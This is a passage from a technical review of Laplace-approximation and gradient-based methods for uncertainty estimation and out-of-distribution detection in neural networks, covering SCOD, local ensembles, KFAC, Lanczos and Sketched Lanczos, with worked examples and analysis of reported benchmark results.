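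They illustrate the difference with a two-parameter classifier whose logit is 5 tanh(wx + b), trained on data that switch from class 0 to class 1 as x increases. The slope w is almost certainly positive, so the true posterior is skewed. The Gaussian approximation is symmetric and extends to negative slopes. With a negative slope, the original network reverses the classes, whereas the linearised version extrapolates linearly from the trained parameters.

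On CIFAR-10, using a layer-by-layer approximation of G, accuracy was 21.7% for the original network with sampled parameters, 81.4% for the linearised network, and 80.9% for the trained network alone. The linearised model can still fit worse than the trained network. On a small dataset of handwritten digits, its average negative log-likelihood on test data was 0.250, against 0.094 for the trained network. A version that also refines the posterior, which takes more computation, reached 0.150.

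Immer and colleagues tested novelty detection using the entropy of the averaged prediction as the score. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 84.3 with linearised predictions, 79.2 without any Bayesian treatment and 68.9 with sampled networks. When a network trained on Fashion-MNIST had to detect handwritten digits, the figures were 95.5, 86.4 and 94.5. Linearised predictions did best on both tasks. The paper states that sampling is consistently the worst, but on the second task it did better than the network without Bayesian treatment.

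*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) offers an alternative to linearising. It keeps the original network and replaces Gaussian sampling with a diffusion process. It confirms that ordinary sampling underfits severely and reports that the diffusion slightly outperforms linearised Laplace, both on familiar data and in detecting novel data.

### SCOD: the expected change in the prediction

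Sharma and colleagues skip the averaging of predictions. They ask how much the predicted distribution at a test input would change, on average, if the parameters moved according to the posterior. For a small parameter change δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀF_test δ, where F_test is the Fisher matrix of the test input alone. When δ has mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of δᵀF_test δ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of F_test Σ, so the score is

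Tr(F_test Σ).

Since F_test = JᵀΛJ, where Λ is now evaluated at the test input, the score also equals Tr(Λ V(x)), the Laplace variance of the outputs weighted by how strongly the predicted distribution depends on them. In regression with noise of variance 1, Λ is the identity and SCOD ranks inputs by the sum of the outputs' Laplace variances.

Λ depends on the type of output. For count data it is the predicted count, according to Immer's thesis, so the same uncertainty about the raw output gets more weight when the prediction is large.

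SCOD's constants look unusual. Sharma and colleagues leave out the ½ in the KL approximation and use the covariance

½ (G + I/(2ε²))⁻¹,

where ε² is the prior variance. The standard formula would be (G + I/ε²)⁻¹. Theirs equals (2G + I/ε²)⁻¹, as if every training example appeared twice. Setting α = 1/(2ε²) turns it into ½(G + αI)⁻¹, and the leading ½ multiplies every score equally. SCOD with prior variance ε² therefore ranks inputs exactly as the standard formula does with prior variance 2ε².

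### Why cutting the rank overestimates uncertainty

The covariance matrix has one row and column per parameter, so no detector can store it for a large network. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a low-rank matrix plus a simple one, avoids this:

(G + αI)⁻¹ = (1/α) [ I − Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) · vᵢvᵢᵀ ].

One can check it one eigenvector at a time, since (1/α)(1 − λ/(λ + α)) = 1/(λ + α). Let L be a matrix with one column per output such that F_test = LLᵀ. Leaving out SCOD's factor of ½, the score becomes

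(1/α) [ ‖L‖² − Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) · ‖Lᵀvᵢ‖² ],

where ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score starts from the prior variance and subtracts what the training data explain, direction by direction. Directions with λᵢ far below α subtract almost nothing, so Sharma and colleagues keep only the k largest eigenvalues, which they estimate from random projections (sketches) of the Fisher matrix.

Every subtracted term is zero or positive, so leaving some out can only raise the score. Equivalently, the cut treats each discarded direction as if the training data had no effect on it. Sharma and colleagues bound the resulting error by

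(1/α) ‖L‖² (rank − k) · λₖ/(λₖ + α).

This bound is usually too loose to help. In one of their experiments the Fisher matrix can have rank 5,000 and k is 50, so the factor (rank − k) is up to 4,950, although the whole score can never exceed ‖L‖²/α. Because the squared lengths ‖Lᵀvᵢ‖² add up to at most ‖L‖², a tighter bound on the error is (1/α)‖L‖² times the first discarded weight, λₖ₊₁/(λₖ₊₁ + α).

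Sharma and colleagues consider an overestimate suitable for safety-critical uses, where too much caution is better than too little. That argument holds if the alarm threshold is a fixed amount of uncertainty. But a detector usually sets its threshold from the scores of familiar inputs, and the cut inflates these scores most, because the gradients of familiar inputs lie in directions that the training data constrain. Suppose α = 1 and the cut discards a direction with eigenvalue 9. A familiar input with a gradient of length 3 along that direction has a true variance of 0.9 but a truncated score of 9. A novel input with a gradient of length 2 along a direction with eigenvalue 0 scores 4 with or without the cut. The cut reverses the order of the two inputs, so a threshold high enough to accept the familiar one also accepts the novel one.

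### What SCOD's experiments found

Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with four other detectors on three regression tasks and three classification tasks.

- **Wine:** predict a quality score for red wines; white wines are novel.
- **Rotated digits:** predict the angle of a handwritten 2; other angles and other digits are novel.
- **TaxiNet:** predict an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a wing camera, after fine-tuning on simulated clear mornings; clouds and later times of day are novel.
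- **Digits 0 and 1, and digits 0 to 4:** classify the digit; the remaining digits and images of clothing are novel.
- **CIFAR-10:** classify five of the ten classes with a pretrained DenseNet-121; images from TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, are novel.

The table gives AUROC in percent. "Last layers" is SCOD restricted to the final part of the network. KFAC Laplace is a Laplace approximation that ignores interactions between layers and combines the predictions of networks sampled from its posterior. The deep ensemble consists of five separately trained networks. For the network alone, the score is a constant in regression and the entropy of the prediction in classification.

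| Task | SCOD | SCOD, last layers | Local ensembles | KFAC Laplace | Deep ensemble | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 96.6 | 96.3 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 50.0 |
| Rotated digits | 90.9 | 95.2 | 67.7 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 50.0 |
| TaxiNet | 99.5 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.2 | 97.2 |
| Digits 0 to 4 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 95.8 |
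| CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | not reported | 92.2 |

SCOD is clearly useful in regression, where the network gives no uncertainty of its own. In classification it improves little on the entropy of the prediction. On CIFAR-10 the full version did worse than entropy, and the last-layer version did one point better. Sharma and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, on which entropy beat the last-layer version, 91.7 to 90.5.

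In a second TaxiNet test, Sharma and colleagues checked whether the score predicts the network's mistakes. They took clear-weather images from the whole day and counted an input as novel if the network's error on it exceeded a set limit. SCOD did about as well as the deep ensemble and better than the other methods that work on an already trained network. This test is closer to practice than a change of dataset, because an operator needs to know when the system's output is wrong.

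The best choice of layers depended on the novel data. On CIFAR-10, using only the last linear layer worked best for detecting the five held-out classes, while for house numbers and TinyImageNet it was best to use more than one layer but not the whole network. Sharma and colleagues suggest that early layers detect generic patterns common to most images, and that including more parameters makes the low-rank approximation worse.

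Some of SCOD's success may also come from gradient length alone. For TaxiNet, k was 7 in a network with 11.2 million parameters, so the score is the squared length of L minus seven terms. Sharma and colleagues found on the rotated digits that AUROC rises with k, with diminishing returns, but they started at k = 1 and so did not test the length alone.

SCOD took 141 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on a consumer graphics card, or 57 when applied only to the last layers. The network alone took 11, and KFAC Laplace took 840 because it runs the network once for each sample of the weights.

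### The local ensemble score as a limit

Multiplying the Laplace variance by α does not change the ranking of inputs, and gives

α V(x) = Σᵢ α/(λᵢ + α) · (g · vᵢ)².

As α shrinks towards zero, the weight α/(λᵢ + α) tends to 1 where λᵢ is zero and to 0 everywhere else. In the limit, only the GGN's null space contributes to the variance, which equals the square of a local ensemble score. Miani and colleagues note that the reasons Madras and colleagues give for discarding eigenvalues apply to both the GGN and the Hessian.

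SCOD is close to this limit even at an ordinary α. It keeps only the top k directions, so every discarded direction has a weight of exactly 1, while a kept direction has a weight near 0 if its eigenvalue is far above α. Sharma and colleagues report that the top k eigenvalues are nearly always that large, and that changing the prior scale on the rotated digits made little difference unless the prior was very tight. With one output and unit noise, the SCOD score is then nearly the square of the local ensemble score with m = k.

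That makes the result on the rotated digits surprising. The network has one output, and both methods kept 50 eigenvectors, yet SCOD had an AUROC of 90.9 and local ensembles had 67.7. Sharma and colleagues attribute the weakness of local ensembles to estimating the Hessian from small batches, but on this task their implementation used all 5,000 training images. The gap more likely comes from the difference between the Hessian and the Fisher matrix, or from errors in computing the eigenvectors.

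### Three gradients, four scores

A network with two parameters shows how far the scores can disagree. Suppose α = 1 and G = diag(99, 0), which is the GGN of a linear regression with unit noise and eleven copies of the training input (3, 0). The loss is sharply curved along the first direction, and the data do not constrain the second. The Laplace weights are 1/100 and 1.

| Gradient | In-subspace norm (small = novel) | Cosine (small = novel) | Residual (large = novel) | Laplace variance (large = novel) |
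|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (30, 3) | 30 | 0.995 | 3 | 18 |

The third gradient is the most familiar of the three by the in-subspace norm, which GradOrth uses, and almost perfectly familiar by the cosine, which GradPCA uses. But it is the most novel by the residual, which is the local ensemble score, and by the Laplace variance. All four scores use the same gradients and the same matrix.

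Length accounts for most of the disagreement between the cosine and the Laplace variance. Of the third input's variance of 18, half comes from the free direction (3² × 1) and half from the sharp one (30² / 100). The data determine the first parameter well, but the input multiplies the small remaining error by 30. In Woodbury form, this input has a prior variance of 909, of which the data remove 891, or 98%. They remove 99% for the first input and nothing for the second. The inputs rank in the same order by percentage removed as by cosine, but in a different order by the variance that remains, which is the Laplace variance.

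The two rankings are therefore useful for different purposes. The second input should stand out when looking for inputs that use parameters in an unfamiliar way, but the third should stand out when looking for predictions that could be far off, since its prediction has a standard deviation of 4.2. A detector that normalises the gradient is not suited to finding such predictions.

### Softmax saturation

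In classification, SCOD multiplies the variance of the logits by a term that depends on the prediction. For several classes this term is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose diagonal entries sum to 1 − Σ_c p_c². The sum is 0.66 when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It falls to 0.04 when they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and to zero at complete certainty. The formula for the factor L in the appendix of Sharma and colleagues' paper is the transpose of the correct one. The appendix version also vanishes at certainty but weights the classes differently.

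In classification, the factor that weights the gradient is the variance of the predicted label, which is one measure of the network's output uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues write that their score does not directly use this uncertainty, which is true in regression but not in classification. The dependence may help explain why SCOD stayed within two points of the entropy baseline on all three classification tasks.

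Suppose the three gradients above come from a two-class network with one logit, and that each input's logit is a third of its gradient's first entry. G and α are unchanged. The third input is from a class that was not in the training data, but its logit is 10.

| Gradient | Probability of the predicted class | Logit variance | SCOD score | Exact average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 73% | 0.09 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
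| (0, 1) | 50% | 1 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| (30, 3) | 99.995% | 18 | 0.0004 | 0.025 |

SCOD ranks the third input as by far the most familiar. Its score is about twenty times lower than the training input's, although its logit is two hundred times as uncertain. SCOD can therefore fail to flag a novel input when the network is confidently wrong about it.

The last column averages the KL divergence over the Gaussian distribution of the logit without the second-order approximation, and the third input then scores higher than the first. The approximation uses only the curvature at a logit of 10, where small changes in the logit barely affect the probability. But the logit's standard deviation is 4.2, so the prediction flips to the other class in about 1% of the networks in the posterior. With one logit, the exact average is a one-dimensional integral and easy to compute. It only partly solves the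 problem, because it would also be close to zero at a logit of 25 with the same variance.

The other option is to drop the factor and use the variance of the logits, Tr V(x), as Miani and colleagues do. In the example this gives 0.09, 1 and 18, and high confidence no longer lowers the score. The closest thing to a direct test of this choice is Madras and colleagues' experiment with celebrity photographs, which compares a loss-gradient score that also shrinks as the network becomes more confident with an output-gradient score that does not. Each score did better on two of the four tasks, so the experiment doesn't settle which is preferable.

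Even when the factor is dropped at the test input, G still contains it for every training example, so a network that classifies its training set with near certainty has a GGN close to zero. The variance then approaches the squared gradient length divided by α for every input, familiar or not, and further training that only makes the network more confident brings the variance closer to that limit. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) goes to that extreme by design, replacing the curvature with the identity matrix.

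### Confidence far from the data

A third approach is to use the Laplace variance to correct the predicted probability. For two classes, averaging the probability over the Gaussian distribution of the logit gives approximately

σ( f(x) / √(1 + πV(x)/8) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. A large variance pulls the probability towards one half but never past it. The predicted class therefore stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

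*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses this formula to address a known defect of ReLU networks. Such a network is piecewise linear in its input. As one scales up an input, it eventually stays within one linear piece, where the logit generally grows in proportion to the distance from the origin and the confidence tends to 100%. The gradient with respect to the parameters also grows in proportion to this distance, so the variance grows with the square of the distance. The formula's numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and the corrected confidence levels off below 100%.

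In the example, the correction lowers the confidence in the third input from 99.995% to 97.1%. Multiplying the input by any larger number would raise it to at most 97.7%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general limit for the whole network and a similar one for a Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone:

σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min(Σ)/8) ),

where μ is the vector of trained last-layer weights and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance. In the example this guarantees only that confidence stays below 99.5%. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance belongs to the sharpest direction, so the guarantee weakens as the training data fix any one direction more firmly.

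The theorems cover only two classes, and Kristiadi and colleagues rely on experiments for problems with more. The theorems also describe what happens as an input moves infinitely far along a straight line, so they have little bearing on an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object.

Corrected confidence doesn't reliably measure novelty either. In the example, it is 72.8% for the training input, 50% for the second input and 97.1% for the third. A detector that flags low confidence would still rank the third input as the least novel, because the correction lowers confidence without distinguishing noise from lack of data.

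The correction again depends on the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues show that confidence falls as the prior variance rises, and that the original overconfidence returns as the variance approaches zero. Making the variance as large as possible would also make the network underconfident on familiar inputs. Immer and colleagues chose the variance by the likelihood of held-out validation data. Those data come from the training distribution, so they show how strong the correction can be before it harms predictions on familiar inputs, but they give no direct evidence of how strong it should be for novel ones.

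## Storing the curvature of a large network

The Laplace variance, SCOD and the local ensemble score all use the leading eigenvectors of a curvature matrix. Each eigenvector has one entry per parameter, so a rank-k approximation for a network with P parameters requires storing k × P numbers. The 3,000 eigenvectors for Madras and colleagues' largest network took 16 gigabytes. The same memory would hold only 20 eigenvectors for an image transformer with 197 million parameters. An 80-gigabyte graphics card would hold about 100, with no room left for the network itself.

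### What the usual shortcuts discard

| Shortcut | Numbers stored | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | P | All interactions between parameters |
| Kronecker factors (KFAC) | Two square matrices per layer | Interactions between layers, and the pairing of features with errors within a layer |
| Last layer, or another subset | The curvature of that subset | All uncertainty about the other parameters |
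| Low rank | k × P | All but the k sharpest directions |

The diagonal approximation can miss novel inputs. In the three-point regression example, the full curvature matrix gives the novel input (3, 1) a leverage of 5.8 and the training input (3, 2) a leverage of 1. Keeping only the diagonal changes these to 0.75 and 1.09, so the novel input scores lower than the training input. This happens because only the combination of features in (3, 1) is new, and the diagonal contains no information about combinations.

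KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately. For one example, the gradient with respect to a layer's weights is ehᵀ, as in GradOrth, with h the layer's input and e the error at its output. The layer's Fisher matrix averages the products of the entries of hhᵀ and eeᵀ over the training data. KFAC averages hhᵀ and eeᵀ separately and approximates the Fisher matrix by the Kronecker product of the two averages. Storing only these averages for the last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 5.2 million numbers instead of 4.2 trillion.

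Suppose half the training examples have the feature vector (1, 0) and the error (1, 0), and the other half have (0, 1) for both. No training gradient pairs the first feature with the second error, so the exact curvature for that pairing is zero. KFAC gives all four pairings a curvature of ¼, so the unseen pairing looks as familiar as the seen ones. GradOrth also fails to distinguish them. KFAC also drops the interactions between layers, and dropping them made a large difference in Granziol and Juarev's test on a language model.

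The last-layer approximation treats every earlier parameter as known exactly. An input with ordinary last-layer features therefore looks familiar, even if its gradient in earlier layers is very unusual. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) tries to enrich this approximation with features from the neural tangent kernel.

SCOD's better results when it uses only the last layers may come partly from a higher rank. On the two largest networks, Sharma and colleagues raised the rank of the last-layer version as far as their graphics card allowed, since more eigenvectors fit in memory when each covers fewer parameters.

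### SCOD's randomised sketch

Multiplying a curvature matrix by a random vector ω gives Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ · ω)vᵢ, a mixture of the eigenvectors weighted by their eigenvalues. The sharp directions dominate the mixture, so a modest number of such products span nearly the same subspace as the leading eigenvectors. SCOD uses this to find them in one pass over the training data:

1. Draw two random matrices with P columns, Ω with 2k + 1 rows and Ψ with 4k + 3 rows.
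2. For each training example, compute a matrix L with P rows and one column per output, such that LLᵀ is the example's Fisher matrix. This takes one backward pass per output.
3. Add (ΩL)Lᵀ to one running total and (ΨL)Lᵀ to another. Multiplying in this order avoids ever forming a P × P matrix.
4. After the last example, use the first total to find the leading directions and the second to estimate the curvature within them. Keep the top k eigenvectors.

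The totals together have (6k + 4) × P entries, so preparation takes about six times as much memory as the final result. The sketch makes large datasets manageable, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that its memory use still grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

### Why the Lanczos iteration loses orthogonality

Each matrix-vector product with the GGN in the Lanczos algorithm takes a pass over the training data and about twice as much computation as the gradient. The algorithm starts with a random vector v₁ of length 1. In each round it multiplies the latest vector by G, subtracts the components along the last two vectors, and rescales the result to length 1. Repeated multiplication by G amplifies the directions of high curvature, so the span of the vectors soon contains good approximations to the leading eigenvectors.

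In exact arithmetic, subtracting the components of Gvᵢ along vᵢ and vᵢ₋₁ leaves a vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Gvⱼ is a combination of v₁ to vⱼ₊₁, and G is symmetric, so (Gvᵢ) · vⱼ = vᵢ · (Gvⱼ) = 0 whenever j < i − 1. The algorithm therefore only needs to keep three vectors in memory.

Computers round their numbers, though. Once the algorithm has found an eigenvector accurately, later vectors should contain none of it, but rounding leaves a trace. If the eigenvalue is large, multiplying by G enlarges the trace, and the algorithm finds the same eigenvector again. Miani and colleagues, who credit this explanation to the numerical analyst Chris Paige, saw several copies of the same eigenvectors after 40 rounds on a network with 44,000 parameters.

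The standard remedy, which Madras and colleagues used, is to make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This requires storing all of them, which again takes k × P numbers. But a detector that only projects onto the subspace can tolerate duplicates. Miani and colleagues skipped this step, made the vectors perpendicular at the end, and compared the top ten directions with those from the version that includes it. The two projections differed by 0.03, on a scale where 0 means identical subspaces and 1 means that one contains a direction perpendicular to the other.

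### Sketching the vectors as they appear

Orthogonalising at the end saves no memory by itself, because the vectors have to be stored until then. In Sketched Lanczos, Miani and colleagues shorten each vector from P entries to s as soon as the algorithm produces it, then orthogonalise the short versions at the end. SCOD's sketch reduces the number of vectors but keeps each at full length.

The shortening operation S flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, applies a Fourier transform, keeps s random entries of the result and rescales them. The Fourier transform spreads out any large entries that a random sample might otherwise miss. If s is large enough, S nearly preserves the length of every vector in the subspace. A random matrix with independent entries would also work, but for 4 million parameters and s = 10,000 it would have 40 billion entries. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises the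 same storage problem for models with about 100 million parameters. The Fourier version needs only P signs and s positions, but *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that fast transforms of this kind can take more computation than the gradient.

Orthogonalising the sketches works because sketching and orthogonalising nearly commute. Suppose v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and an inner product of 0.60, and their sketches have length 1 and an inner product of 0.62. Orthogonalising the sketches subtracts 0.62 times the first from the second. The same subtraction on the full vectors would leave an inner product of −0.02 instead of 0. In general, let V hold the k full vectors as columns. Orthogonalising the columns of SV gives U_S = SV·R⁻¹, where the k × k matrix R records the subtractions and rescalings. The matching full vectors, which the detector never has to compute, are the columns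 of VR⁻¹. Their sketches have length 1 and are perpendicular, and S nearly preserves lengths, so the full vectors are nearly perpendicular.

For a new input with output gradient J, the score is

‖J‖² − ‖U_Sᵀ S Jᵀ‖²,

the squared length of the gradient minus an estimate of the part in the familiar subspace. It approximates the square of the GGN-based local ensemble score.

Scoring requires storing P + s(k + 1) numbers. With P = 4 million, k = 100 and s = 10,000, that is 5.01 million, compared with 400 million for 100 full eigenvectors. Preparation requires 4P + s(k + 1), or about 17 million. The sketch size needed for a given error grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. Miani and colleagues write that memory also grows this way, but total memory does not, because it includes P. Each sign could be stored in one bit, but transforming a gradient would still require working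 space for all its entries.

The method has one other limitation. It estimates the variance of a prediction but cannot draw sample parameters from the posterior.

### A small difference between two large numbers

Most of a familiar input's gradient may lie in the subspace, in which case its score is a small difference between two large numbers. The main text of the Sketched Lanczos paper and Miani's thesis both say that sketching changes the score by at most a factor of 1 ± ε. The lemma in the paper's appendix proves only a weaker bound, that the error is at most ε times the squared length of the whole gradient.

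Suppose ε is 2%. A familiar input with a squared gradient length of 100, 99 of it in the subspace, has a true score of 1 and a sketched score between −1 and 3. A novel input with the same squared length and a true score of 20 has a sketched score between 18 and 22, so the two remain easy to separate. But a familiar input with a squared length of 1,000 and a true score of 10 can have a sketched score from −10 to 30, and may rank as more novel than the novel input. Wu and colleagues' 200 principal components left 0.7% of the squared length of familiar gradients outside the subspace. An error of 2% would be about three times that amount.

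The stronger claim fails for an input whose gradient lies entirely in the subspace. Its true score is 0, and any multiple of 0 is 0. But its sketched score is the gradient's exact squared length minus its sketched squared length, which is rarely 0.

Computing both terms from the sketch would solve this. The quantity ‖SJᵀ‖² − ‖U_SᵀSJᵀ‖² is the squared distance from the sketched gradient to the sketched subspace. If S nearly preserves the length of every combination of the gradient and the Lanczos vectors, sketching changes this distance only by a factor close to 1. Miani and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the gradient's exact length for the first term.

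The paper's rule of thumb for the error is ε ≈ √(kC/s), where C is the number of outputs. With its experimental settings, this gives 0.04 for the largest network, 0.28 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.15 for the clothing classifier. An error of 1.15 times the squared length is larger than any possible score, so the bound guarantees nothing for the clothing classifier. Typical errors are smaller, since an estimate of squared length from a random sketch with 1,000 entries is usually off by a few percent.

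Miani and colleagues also measured the error on an artificial matrix with a million rows and a rank of 100. A higher rank and a larger sketch both reduced the error. But half of each test gradient's squared length lay outside the subspace, so the experiment did not cover the difficult case where only a small fraction lies outside.

Scores that invert the curvature have a related problem, because preserving distances between a fixed set of vectors, the usual justification for random projections, doesn't control the error from inverting a sketched matrix. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses sketches of gᵀ(F + αI)⁻¹g′, where g is a training gradient and g′ a test gradient. For gradients in the range of F, it proves that a sketch without damping needs at least as many rows as the rank of F. With damping, the required size depends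 on the effective dimension, Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of F. For eigenvalues of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0 with α = 1, the effective dimension is 1.9.

The part of a test gradient in the null space of F does not affect the exact value, but it does affect the sketched one. Hu and colleagues bound this error by a quantity proportional to the length of that part and inversely proportional to the square root of the sketch size, so halving the bound takes a sketch four times as large. Novel inputs tend to have more of their gradient in the null space, so they are the most susceptible to this error.

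### Results at a fixed memory budget

Miani and colleagues let each method store about 3P numbers. The baselines that store eigenvectors had rank 3, while Sketched Lanczos reached ranks of 30 to 132. The table gives AUROC in percent. "Local ensembles" uses the GGN, and the deep ensemble consists of three separately trained networks.

| Network and parameters | Familiar data | Novel data | Sketched Lanczos | Local ensembles | SCOD | Diagonal Laplace | Deep ensemble |
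|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 15,910 | Digits | Clothing | 26 | 27 | 27 | 94 | 94 |
| | | Japanese characters | 42 | 30 | 31 | 98 | 96 |
| | | Rotated digits | 59 | 49 | 51 | 73 | 71 |
| LeNet, 44,426 | Clothing | Digits | 94 | 80 | 84 | 68 | 92 |
| | | Rotated clothing | 74 | 70 | 71 | 61 | 79 |
| ResNet, 272,378 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 76 | 67 | 68 | 55 | 46 |
| | | CIFAR-100 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 52 | 51 |
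| | | Corrupted images | 57 | 57 | 58 | 52 | 50 |
| Visual attention network, 3.9 million | Faces | Food | 95 | 93 | 94 | 80 | 88 |
| | | Faces with glasses, moustache or beard | 72 | 67 | 68 | 52 | 63 |
| Swin transformer, 197 million | ImageNet | Eight held-out classes, average | 62 | 58 | not run | 53 | not run |

Sketched Lanczos did as well as or better than the rank-3 methods in most rows. On the smallest network, it scored 14 to 68 points below diagonal Laplace, which stores only P numbers, and did worse than guessing on clothing and Japanese characters. It also scored below the deep ensemble on rotated clothing, and one point below SCOD on corrupted images. For odometers, one of the held-out ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 37, compared with 41 for local ensembles and 52 for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the parameters visited late in training.

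The rank-3 scores nearly equal the squared length of the gradient, since they subtract only three terms from it. The Laplace version subtracts slightly less. This may explain why local ensembles and low-rank Laplace had identical results in most rows for the first four networks. Miani and colleagues did not include the gradient's length as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the eigenvectors contribute.

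Miani and colleagues left out 5 of the 19 types of image corruption and 2 of the 10 held-out ImageNet classes because no method reached an AUROC of 50 on them, which makes all the methods look better. The ImageNet results also come from a single trained network.

The memory budget for Sketched Lanczos counts only the s × k entries of the sketched vectors. The paper's formula also counts P signs, which brings the total to about 4P on every network except the one for faces, where it is 1.3P. The comparison makes a similar allowance for SCOD by counting only the memory it uses when scoring, not the much larger amount it needs during preparation. SCOD could not run on ImageNet because it needs the full output gradient, which would take 786 gigabytes for one image.

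With a memory budget of 10P, the other methods narrowed the gap with Sketched Lanczos. On house numbers, local ensembles rose from 67 to 72 and SCOD from 68 to 75, while Sketched Lanczos stayed at 76. When the clothing classifier was tested on digits, Sketched Lanczos rose by one point to 95, local ensembles rose by eight to 88, and a deep ensemble of ten reached 99. Sketching therefore has the largest advantage when memory is tight, as Miani and colleagues claim.

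They left KFAC out of the comparison because they knew of no formula for skip connections or attention layers, though KFAC would have applied to their two smallest networks. Attention layers also contain ordinary weight matrices (query, key and value), and *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes Kronecker-factored Laplace approximations for these.

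### Projecting without stored eigenvectors

Miani's thesis explains how *Bayes without Underfitting* projects onto the GGN's null space without storing eigenvectors. A parameter change leaves all training predictions unchanged, to first order, only if it does so for every batch. The method therefore projects a vector onto the directions that leave the first batch's predictions unchanged to first order, then onto those for the second batch, and so on, and repeats the cycle.

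Suppose two batches have one example each, with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the starting vector is (1, 1, 1). After one cycle the vector becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 1), and after two (−0.25, 0.25, 1). It approaches (0, 0, 1), the only direction free for both batches. The error halves with each cycle because the two gradients are 45 degrees apart. Smaller angles slow convergence, which may matter in classification, where images of the same class have similar gradients.

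Each batch needs a small square matrix with one row for every output of every example. For 50,000 images, ten classes and batches of 16, these matrices contain 80 million numbers in total. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, they would contain 20 trillion. The thesis therefore offers a version that uses one loss gradient per image, which reduces the ImageNet total to 20 million. This version preserves only the loss on each training example rather than the predictions, so it leaves more directions unconstrained.

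The reduced version can make predictions on familiar data considerably worse. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5% and raised the average negative log-likelihood from 0.42 to 2.64. On house numbers, the change was negligible. The full version matched the trained network almost exactly on every dataset, as intended, so it didn't improve calibration on familiar data.

One projection takes about as long as several epochs of training, so this method is too slow to score new inputs as they arrive. Unlike Sketched Lanczos, it can draw parameter samples in advance.

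### Other low-rank methods since 2024

A low-rank method must also assign a variance to the directions it discards. SCOD gives them the full prior variance. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) instead restricts the posterior to the sharpest directions, which gives all the others zero variance. In the two-parameter example with G = diag(99, 0) and α = 1, keeping only the sharp direction lowers the variance for the gradient (0, 1) from 1 to 0, so the method assigns no uncertainty to the most unfamiliar direction. The paper acknowledges the risk of overconfidence and recommends keeping many weakly curved directions. It chooses the number by checking how often prediction intervals contain the true values on held-out data. If those data resemble the training data, the check provides little evidence about novel inputs.

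The *laplax* toolbox (2025) makes these approximations easier to use. It computes products with the curvature matrix without forming it, finds leading eigenvectors with Lanczos or a related algorithm, and represents the posterior as a low-rank matrix plus a scaled diagonal.

*Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* (Magnani, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) applied low-rank linearised Laplace to networks that predict the solutions of differential equations. The experiments applied it only to the parameters of the last main block. Computing the low-rank GGN required the most computation, which grew with the size of the network, the rank and the amount of data.

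In their tests, the curvature made almost no difference on familiar data and a very large one on unfamiliar data. They compared the Laplace version with one that gives every parameter the same variance, using the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. On familiar two-dimensional flows, the Laplace version scored −2.93 and the equal-variance version −2.89. When they reversed part of the flow and added a heat source and a heat sink, the scores rose to 1.16 and 37.7, respectively. An ensemble of ten networks scored better in both cases, with −5.31 and −1.01, but took ten training runs. In a separate test with only 25 training simulations, the Laplace version did better than the ensemble, scoring −2.08 against −0.81. These scores measure how well the stated uncertainty matches the errors, not how well it detects novel inputs.

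### Language models

For language models, researchers have mostly reduced the number of parameters they treat as uncertain. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by keeping its weights fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix. Laplace-LoRA places a Gaussian over only these added matrices, so it ignores uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

Even this needs further shortcuts. If a model's weight matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have rank 8, each thin matrix has one Kronecker factor with 64 entries and another with 16.8 million. Adapting three weight matrices in each of 32 layers, with two thin matrices for each, then takes 3.2 billion numbers. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Laplace-LoRA has to compress the factors with a truncated singular value decomposition and needs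 backpropagation through the model at test time. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the expert layers of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Both Kronecker factors are large in these layers, so the method compresses both with randomised low-rank methods.

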